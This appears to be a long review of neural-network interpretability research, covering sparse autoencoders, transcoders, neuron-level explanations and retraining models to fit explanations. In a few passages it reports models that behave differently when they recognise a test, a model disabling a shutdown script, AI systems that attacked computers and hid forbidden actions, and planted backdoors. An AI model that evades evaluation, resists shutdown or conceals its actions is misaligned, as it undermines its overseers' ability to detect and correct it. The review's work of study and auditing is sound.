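They examined by hand what activates a few of the features and how those features affect the model's output. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature to write "let's". This is good evidence about that feature, but they picked it out themselves, and the same dictionary had other apostrophe features for contexts such as "I'll" and "don't".

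The next step is to insert the copy into the model and measure the loss gap. In 2024 this gave the discouraging GPT-4 result, in which the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error predictably, but bigger language models need bigger dictionaries to reach the same error. Their formula also fit much better when it included a minimum error that remains however many features are added. One explanation they consider is that activations contain other structure, or noise, that a sparse sum can't capture.

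The fit also varies within a model. He and colleagues recovered most of Qwen3-1.7B's performance in the first two layers, much less in the next three, and gradually more after that. SAEs for the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, did worse than SAEs for the residual stream. Allowing more active features hardly changed the share of the activations' variance that the copy captured, but it improved the model's predictions. So a researcher who tunes an SAE on reconstruction error may miss changes that strongly affect later layers.

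Researchers who build circuits out of SAE features usually keep track of what the copy leaves out. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes the activation as

a = Σ xᵢdᵢ + ε

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and ε is the error. Adding ε back makes the total exactly right, so the model behaves as it did before. The explanation is no more complete, since ε is a list of numbers without a name, but at least the circuit shows where the unexplained part enters.

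### Training on the network's output

The training loss of an ordinary SAE counts all errors of the same size equally. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the reconstruction loss whether it is in a direction that strongly affects the language model's prediction or one that has no effect on it. Braun and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained by running the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction and penalizing changes in the model's output.

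The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used the loss

½ · (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

and reset α for every batch so that the two terms had the same size. The equal weighting is a decision by the researcher, and so is keeping the reconstruction term at all. Training on the KL divergence alone makes the copy of the activation worse, because different activations can lead to much the same output. An SAE trained in this way could predict the right tokens while sending the later layers through states that the original model doesn't use.

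End-to-end training takes roughly four times as much compute as ordinary training, and in some set-ups ten times as much or more. Karvonen therefore trained SAEs in the ordinary way and used the combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This reduced the loss gap by 20 to 50% on Pythia-160M and Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training. It did worse when only 20 features could be active.

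Several other repairs gave similar gains, including small adapters attached to the SAE and small changes to the language model. Changing the language model means the method is no longer purely post-hoc. Combining the repairs added very little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share one easily corrected source of error. If so, part of the loss gap comes from the training target, not from a limit on what sparse features can express.

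However, the better copies did not always explain the network better. On SAEBench, ReLU SAEs improved at isolating single concepts and at changing one fact about a city without changing others, but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier by ablating features. Karvonen still expects the method to help with circuits, because important signals are less likely to be missed when the error term is smaller.

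### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs describe the contents of an activation, but not how the network computed them. Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process each token separately. To follow an SAE feature through an MLP, a researcher would have to consider many neurons at once, and each neuron's effect depends on the input because neurons are nonlinear.

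Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP instead. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, with an encoder, a few active features and a decoder, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. If feature i in one layer writes direction dᵢ into the residual stream, and feature j in a later layer reads the stream along direction wⱼ, then i's direct contribution to j is

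cᵢ · (wⱼ · dᵢ)

The part in brackets depends only on the two transcoders, so it is the same for every input, and researchers can use it to study how features connect before looking at any particular text. If it equals 0.5 and feature i has strength 3, feature i adds 1.5 to feature j.

Anthropic's interpretability team extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A concept that the network carries unchanged through ten layers can then be one feature instead of a chain of ten copies. After replacing all the MLPs, the team can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens, and its arrows show how much each node contributes directly to the next. To make the graph readable, researchers delete the weaker nodes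 and group similar features by hand.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size and sparsity, allows features to skip layers, and decides how much of the graph to delete and which features to group together. The graph also takes the attention patterns from the real run as given, so it can show that information came from an earlier word but not why the model attended to that word.

Transcoders can reproduce a network's behavior quite well. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders at once, with no error terms to correct the result. On 512 prompts, the new pictures were qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical. The test is demanding because errors can build up from one replacement to the next. But it compares only outputs, so it supports behavioral faithfulness, not explanatory faithfulness.

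### Trained features compared with random ones

If an SAE has found the features a network uses, it should do much better than an SAE with arbitrary features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, starting with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, two values that nobody knows for a real network.

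When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Missing the rarer features is a problem for anyone trying to find a rare but dangerous behaviour.

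Real networks come with no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with handicapped ones on Gemma-2-2B. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder, so that chance determined which texts activate a feature. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the directions move, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. Their headline comparison looks bad for trained SAEs:

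| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy when predicting activations from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy when detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a researcher copies some of the feature values for "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

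The baselines do so well partly because the dictionary had 73,728 features. Among that many, some will match a concept such as positive sentiment by luck, and a test that picks the best match will find one of them. The fact-changing test similarly trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, so some of the success that people credit to the features may come from this search.

However, the soft-frozen baseline, which comes closest to the trained SAEs, is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In the model's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a similarity near 0. Turning one of them 37 degrees towards a useful direction raises its similarity to that direction to about 0.6. The baseline can therefore learn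 a lot, and its results mostly show that the tests can't distinguish a roughly aligned dictionary from a better one.

The fully frozen baselines are a fairer test of chance, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58 to 60% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on editing facts. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions more than 0.7 accurate, where guessing gives 0.5. But on detecting concepts, an SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. A good score on that test is therefore almost no evidence that training found anything. Reconstruction and editing scores are evidence only to the extent that they beat a frozen baseline.

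Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They also say a design that beat the baselines by a wide margin would give stronger evidence of real features. They did not test transcoders, which may or may not show the same gaps.

### Different explanations of the same network

Even when training beats chance, it may not give a unique answer. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs that start from different random values learn different sets of features from the same data. The network may have far more features than the dictionary has room for, so that each run finds a different subset. This fits the artificial test, where SAEs missed most of the rare features. If so, it would be a mistake to treat one dictionary as the network's own vocabulary, or to take a feature's absence from it as evidence that the network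 lacks the concept.

Circuits have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed the possible explanations of small networks that compute logical functions and found that several circuits and algorithms could pass the usual tests for the same network. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because the data cannot determine which answer is right. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so the researcher needs another kind of test or an additional assumption.

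One might expect transcoders to escape this, since they have to match the output of every MLP along the way. Two sorting programs whose memory is identical after every step are probably running the same algorithm. But researchers at Anthropic, writing on Transformer Circuits, the team's website, constructed simple cases in which a transcoder and a network still work differently. One uses a network that computes absolute values with two ReLU units for each number:

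yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Suppose the input (1, −2, 3) recurs often in the training data. The true mechanism needs three active units, one for each number. A transcoder can instead use a single feature that activates on this input and outputs (1, 2, 3). The sparsity term penalizes this one feature less than three active units, even though the feature stores an answer that the network calculates.

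*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the write-up of a one-week project, reports a more serious version of this problem. The study used a small logical network with a known mechanism and found that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. Common sparsity penalties can favor this rewriting.

For example, suppose a network has four on/off inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes p, which is on if exactly one of a and b is on, and q, which does the same for c and d. Its second layer outputs "yes" if p and q are both on. When only a and c are on, a faithful transcoder needs three active features, one each for p, q and the output. A cross-layer transcoder can use just one, a first-layer feature that is active only for this input and writes the values of p and q into the first layer's output and "yes"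 into the second's. Twelve such features are enough to reproduce both layers' outputs on all sixteen possible inputs.

The resulting attribution graph has no second step. It always gives the correct answer but misdescribes how the network computes it. A researcher can expose the mistake by switching p off after the first layer. The network's answer then changes to "no", but the graph predicts no change because its "yes" comes directly from the inputs.

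A reader suggested testing for such errors with inputs unlike the training data. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that this might work in real language models but said it would not be enough. Two programs can both multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so even the strangest inputs would not distinguish them. Lange is right, and the example with twelve features shows the same problem, since there are no unusual inputs left to try.

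It's less clear how often this happens in practice. The study offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. If a person reads both circuits as accounts of the same steps, at least one must be misleading, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Letting features skip layers is also reasonable, because networks do carry information forward unchanged. Someone who relies on a particular chain of steps in a graph should therefore test it by intervening on the middle of the chain in the original network.

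### What post-hoc explanations are still good for

A researcher looking for ideas can tolerate an incomplete dictionary much better than one who wants to certify a model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defend SAEs on these grounds in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and they consider SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Their examples include internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place, signs that a model plans ahead, and a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In each case the feature suggests a hypothesis, which a researcher can check by other means.

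If someone already knows what to look for, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset for it instead. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data because it would be easier to interpret, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. Nanda and colleagues still think attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily produce the graphs.

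Anthropic's researchers also still use SAEs. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a variant that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. He et al. found features in their Qwen3 SAEs that are active when the model refuses a request, and turned them up to make it refuse. This shows that the features affect behaviour, but Korznikov's baselines could edit behaviour too, and the result doesn't show that "refusal" is all the features represent.

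A newer post-hoc method explains activations in ordinary language instead of with a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Unlike a list of active features, a description can show how several ideas relate to each other.

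Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and it helped to reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark in which an AI agent must find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to these descriptions beat the alternatives, even without seeing the model's training data.

However, nothing in the training explicitly rewards true descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop their own code, like the explainers and predictors that learned to pass answers to each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. The confirmation matters more, because readers are more likely to believe a fluent sentence about a model's thoughts than a feature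 with a score of 0.19.

### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their priorities

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They think the strongest argument for the change is that their new approach seems to have an impact. They made the change because more capable models now show safety-relevant behaviour that most existing techniques struggle with, and because progress towards complete explanations, including their own, had disappointed them. In their first six months of work on SAEs, they improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but in hindsight they learned little about whether SAEs could do what they wanted. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but they could not say how useful a somewhat smaller error was.

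They list several obstacles to a complete explanation. The approximation error of learned dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". Superposition may spread a feature across several layers. When a researcher ablates one part of a network, another part may compensate, making the ablated part seem less important than it is. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, sample from many possible continuations and call outside tools, so the computation to explain is no longer a single pass through the network. Work on models designed to be interpretable has made some progress, but they see no sign of these techniques becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

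The team now chooses problems related to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of tests because it had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better.

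In another case, DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion between an instruction to finish its maths problems and an instruction to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they had their answer without examining the network's internals.

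One reader of the announcement objected that demanding a practical payoff within about ten years steers people away from basic discoveries, since Newton could hardly have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Another, who had been sceptical for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, and describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Their examples show that simple methods can answer narrow questions, but not that these methods would reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about. The team still recommends SAEs for finding such problems.

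Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

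Lindsey's first reasons are about how badly safety work needs interpretability now, rather than the failures of decomposition. Models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer safety problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led to the decision. They need an answer within weeks, and it only has to be right about that one decision.

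## Using the network's own neurons as the vocabulary

Researchers built learned dictionaries because they thought a network's own neurons were unreadable. If they were wrong, much of the mismatch between networks and explanations comes from a badly chosen vocabulary, and the remedy may be to use the neurons themselves instead of building a better dictionary or retraining the network. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence against using neurons, argued this in October 2026. Researchers at Goodfire, Anthropic and the nonprofit lab Transluce have tested parts of the argument on language models.

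### What a neuron reads and writes

In most current language models, each neuron in an MLP reads the residual stream x along two directions, g and u, and writes to it along a third, w. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) · (u · x)

and it adds a·w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works like a gate. If g · x = 4 and u · x = −2, the activation is about −7.9. If g · x = −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.14.

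A neuron can have strong positive or strong negative activations, which push the later layers in opposite directions. Cammarata counts these as two poles and interprets each separately. The neuron's direction w is the same for every text, and only the activation's sign and strength vary. Because w is already in the network's weights, an explanation written in neurons has no reconstruction error, unlike one written in SAE features.

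### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote on Transformer Circuits that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They had scored the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) was more positive, reporting clean examples both of neurons with a single meaning and of superposition.

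Shone and Dunlap mention two other reasons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, so a neuron's output might mean one thing in early layers and something else in later ones. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, which made it hard to say what any one neuron contributed.

None of this proves superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, superposition is one possible explanation of the polysemanticity researchers observe. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "French" as (1, 1) and "legal text" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the layer has as many neurons as concepts, and the concepts' directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. To show that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, researchers needed to find a circuit that did so.

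### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit

To see what a neuron in an image network detects, researchers often have an optimizer alter an image to maximize the neuron's activation. This can mislead them, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone on Cammarata's essay. Cats and dogs were so common in InceptionV1's training images that the optimizer tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team made the optimizer stay closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked for images that push its value as low as possible.

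They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the jets of water from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. This is a better description than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to flames. But "V shape" is broad enough to fit many unrelated pictures. A stronger test would be to round off the front of a car in a photograph and check whether the activation falls.

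The main evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature fed into a set of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car feature as a combination of dog neurons that later neurons could read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination. According to 高, the team used AI agents to trace and ablate the connections, and found that the "dog neurons" detect objects that face the camera and look alike on both sides. Their signals then go to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

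### Better architecture and more readable neurons

Most of InceptionV1's last layer was unreadable too. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. Ordinary improvements to the network made nearly all of that layer readable, so the best evidence for readable neurons comes from a changed network. Their designers wanted deep layers to learn better, and readability was a side effect. By contrast, Anthropic introduced softmax linear units in 2022 to make neurons easier to read.

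In the formula for conformity training, this is a case where γ was zero and the mismatch fell anyway. That's encouraging for anyone who fears that readable networks must perform worse, but less useful for explaining a network that still has the old faults. Cammarata partly addressed this problem by retraining the original architecture and following the least readable neurons as they developed. These neurons seemed to be spreading into neighbouring concepts rather than collecting unrelated ones.

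Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. The neuron's history explains how they are related, but a user who sees it fire still has to work out which one it detected.

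The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network short of neurons will represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata tested this by reducing one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but each covered more than an original neuron did. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. SAE features responded to a range several times wider than the original neurons did.

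This counts against superposition, but an early layer may be an easy case. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare, and curves are common in photographs. A layer that handles many rare concepts would be a better test. Cammarata trained whole versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons for them. This comes closer to the better test, but the networks still had to learn only the objects in one image collection, which are far fewer than the facts in a language model's training text.

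### Estimates for language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of the neuron poles seem to have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron has several related jobs if a researcher counts the weak activations, and one if not. The tools also make mistakes. Some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. Cammarata included the figure because early readers wanted a rough number, and warns against treating it as precise.

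*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts at every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. On a loss of 2.50 nats, that would be an increase of about 0.07 nats. So the network mostly relies on its strong activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe.

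They then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A language model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and inserting these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

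The 95% is the weakest of these results, because random text is easy to rule out. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American states" would also do well, just as "stop" did for the SAE feature that responds to "don't stop". The 73% is better evidence because it comes from testing the description through its effect on the network. But it applies only to strong activations, so the descriptions may be much less accurate for weaker ones.

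### Circuits made of neurons

Readable neurons are more useful if a small number of them can account for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set each of the others to its average activation.

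Arora and colleagues' first finding was that earlier studies had used a poor baseline. To compare SAEs with "neurons", those studies had used the MLP's outputs, each of which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which favours aligning meanings with single neurons, while nothing similar favours aligning them with single outputs.

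SAE features still did slightly better until the team changed the method for scoring contributions. The usual method estimates each score noisily, from several partly altered runs. The new one, RelP, replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given input, and needs only one calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost destroyed it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with neurons, and these results seem to support that strongly.

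Arora and colleagues also reproduced one of Anthropic's best-known results. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic had found groups of features for these steps using cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

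This match is less surprising because the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions. The interventions are more convincing. Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, and changing any group except "state" altered the top answer as expected from its label. However, they chose the strength of each change from a wide range. Across 50 such questions, they could still usually switch the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

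### Detection, steering and auditing

Anthropic's two-part study, published in November 2026, first re-examines the reasons for giving up on neurons. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama is active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

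Judging neurons by their output makes them look simpler, and it is the right choice for predicting what the model will write. It is less helpful for detecting when a conversation turns to password cracking, because the "John" neuron would also respond to the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested that kind of use directly. They chose neurons based on each neuron's description, the texts that activate it and what it writes into the network, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on such examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when there are enough labels. Neurons are more attractive for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

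Neurons did better at steering, where a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Adding a neuron's output direction worked about as well as adding one found by training. For auditing, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had deliberately planted problems, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears. Fine-tuning had mostly reused what neurons already did, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method needs a version of the model from before the problem arose, which may not exist if the behaviour developed during the main training run.

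They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Explaining the models in terms of neurons provided evidence of this that they could easily have missed by testing only the models' answers.

### Objections to explaining networks with neurons

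A network can have readable neurons and still be too complicated to understand. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's ablation on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up in every family:

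| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to large models. Their loss is lower, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error. But this probably doesn't explain a twentyfold increase, and 286,000 labelled activations per token are too many for anyone to read in any case.

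Circuits for one behaviour are much smaller, but the number of connections grows quickly. Even keeping only the most important connections among 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the agreement behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built a system that groups neurons and describes the groups automatically. Cammarata likewise expects AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. Automation may well work, but the groups and summaries add another layer of explanation, and researchers will have to test its faithfulness too.

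The examples so far are also simple, such as subject-verb agreement or the capital of Texas. Anthropic's interpretability team now has to answer much harder questions, such as why a model attacked a real computer system. Shone and Dunlap's audits come closer to this, but they started from behaviour that someone had planted.

inneratom-ai also suspects that the router accounts for some of the tidiness in mixture-of-experts models. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will look selective because they see only a narrow range of text. In two such models, sorting the tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling, so the suspicion may not apply there.

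Test data can make neurons look tidy in any kind of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model meets something new, so descriptions that work on ordinary text prove little. The post suggests testing with random words, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should help us predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would. Shone and Dunlap cite supporting research from 2021, in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The many animals in the training images likewise helped produce the wrong description of the cat-and-car neuron.

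Some existing results go beyond ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to produce inputs that activated neurons more strongly than anything in their corpus, so the descriptions hold for at least some unfamiliar text. Finding a planted backdoor also requires more than explaining typical behaviour. But predicting which neurons will matter when a model is given a strange prompt is harder than writing text to activate a chosen neuron, and it is closer to what a safety investigator needs.

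## Retraining a finished network to fit an explanation

Researchers who build circuits out of SAE features usually add the SAEs' errors back in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, does this after every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupts a model, so the readable part of a circuit depends on a part that nobody has interpreted. Researchers can instead retrain the model until it works without the error terms.

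### Adapting a language model to a sparse autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA keeps each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

W·x + A·B·x

where A has r columns, B has r rows, and r is small. In a model whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers, a square weight matrix has about 5.3 million entries. With r = 64, A and B have about 295,000 between them, and training adjusts only those.

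The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a finished SAE and freeze it.
2. Insert it into the model, so that later layers receive only its copy of the activation, without the error term.
3. Add LoRA adapters to the later layers.
4. Run the original model and the adapted one on the same text, and adjust the adapters to reduce the KL divergence between their predictions.

The adapted model is trained to match the original model's prediction, not the token that came next in the text. If the original gives "Mary" a probability of 70%, the adapted model should too, even where the text continues with "John". Training on the actual tokens would also reward the model for learning new things from the text, which is not the purpose.

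On Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap. The loss fell further with seven SAEs in the model at once, because each one then copies activations that the earlier ones have already distorted. Adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats, which raised the typical probability of the correct token from about 0.04% to about 6%. Reducing the loss with several SAEs in place is useful for studying circuits, which usually run through several layers.

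Although predictions improved on average, they got worse on 37% of tokens. The features stayed about as readable as before, since an automated test of how well descriptions fit them gave 0.832 before adaptation and 0.830 after. When Chen and colleagues adapted only the layer immediately after the SAE, they got 88% of the full gain.

### What the adapted model has learned

When retraining changes only the layers after the SAE, a given text still produces the same activation, the same copy and the same error. The SAE therefore describes the original network exactly as well as it did before, and the loss gap is smaller only because the later layers have learned to use the copy. The readability score can't really change either, since each feature still fires on the same text.

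Some of what the later layers learn may be harmless. If the SAE outputs every feature at 0.9 times its true strength, the next layer can compensate by multiplying its input by 1.11. Other adaptations change what the network computes. Suppose the SAE has a feature for legal text but none for French, and the next layer has to detect whether text is French. Of 100 legal texts, 80 are in French. With the SAE inserted, the layer receives no signal for French and misclassifies those 80. After adaptation, it can treat legal text as evidence of French, so it classifies those 80 correctly but misclassifies the other 20.

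The loss falls, although the model now predicts 20 texts less well. A researcher who examined the adapted model would correctly find that it writes French because the text is legal, but that explanation would be false of the original model. Guesses of this kind may partly explain why predictions got worse on 37% of tokens, but ordinary training noise could also push individual predictions in either direction.

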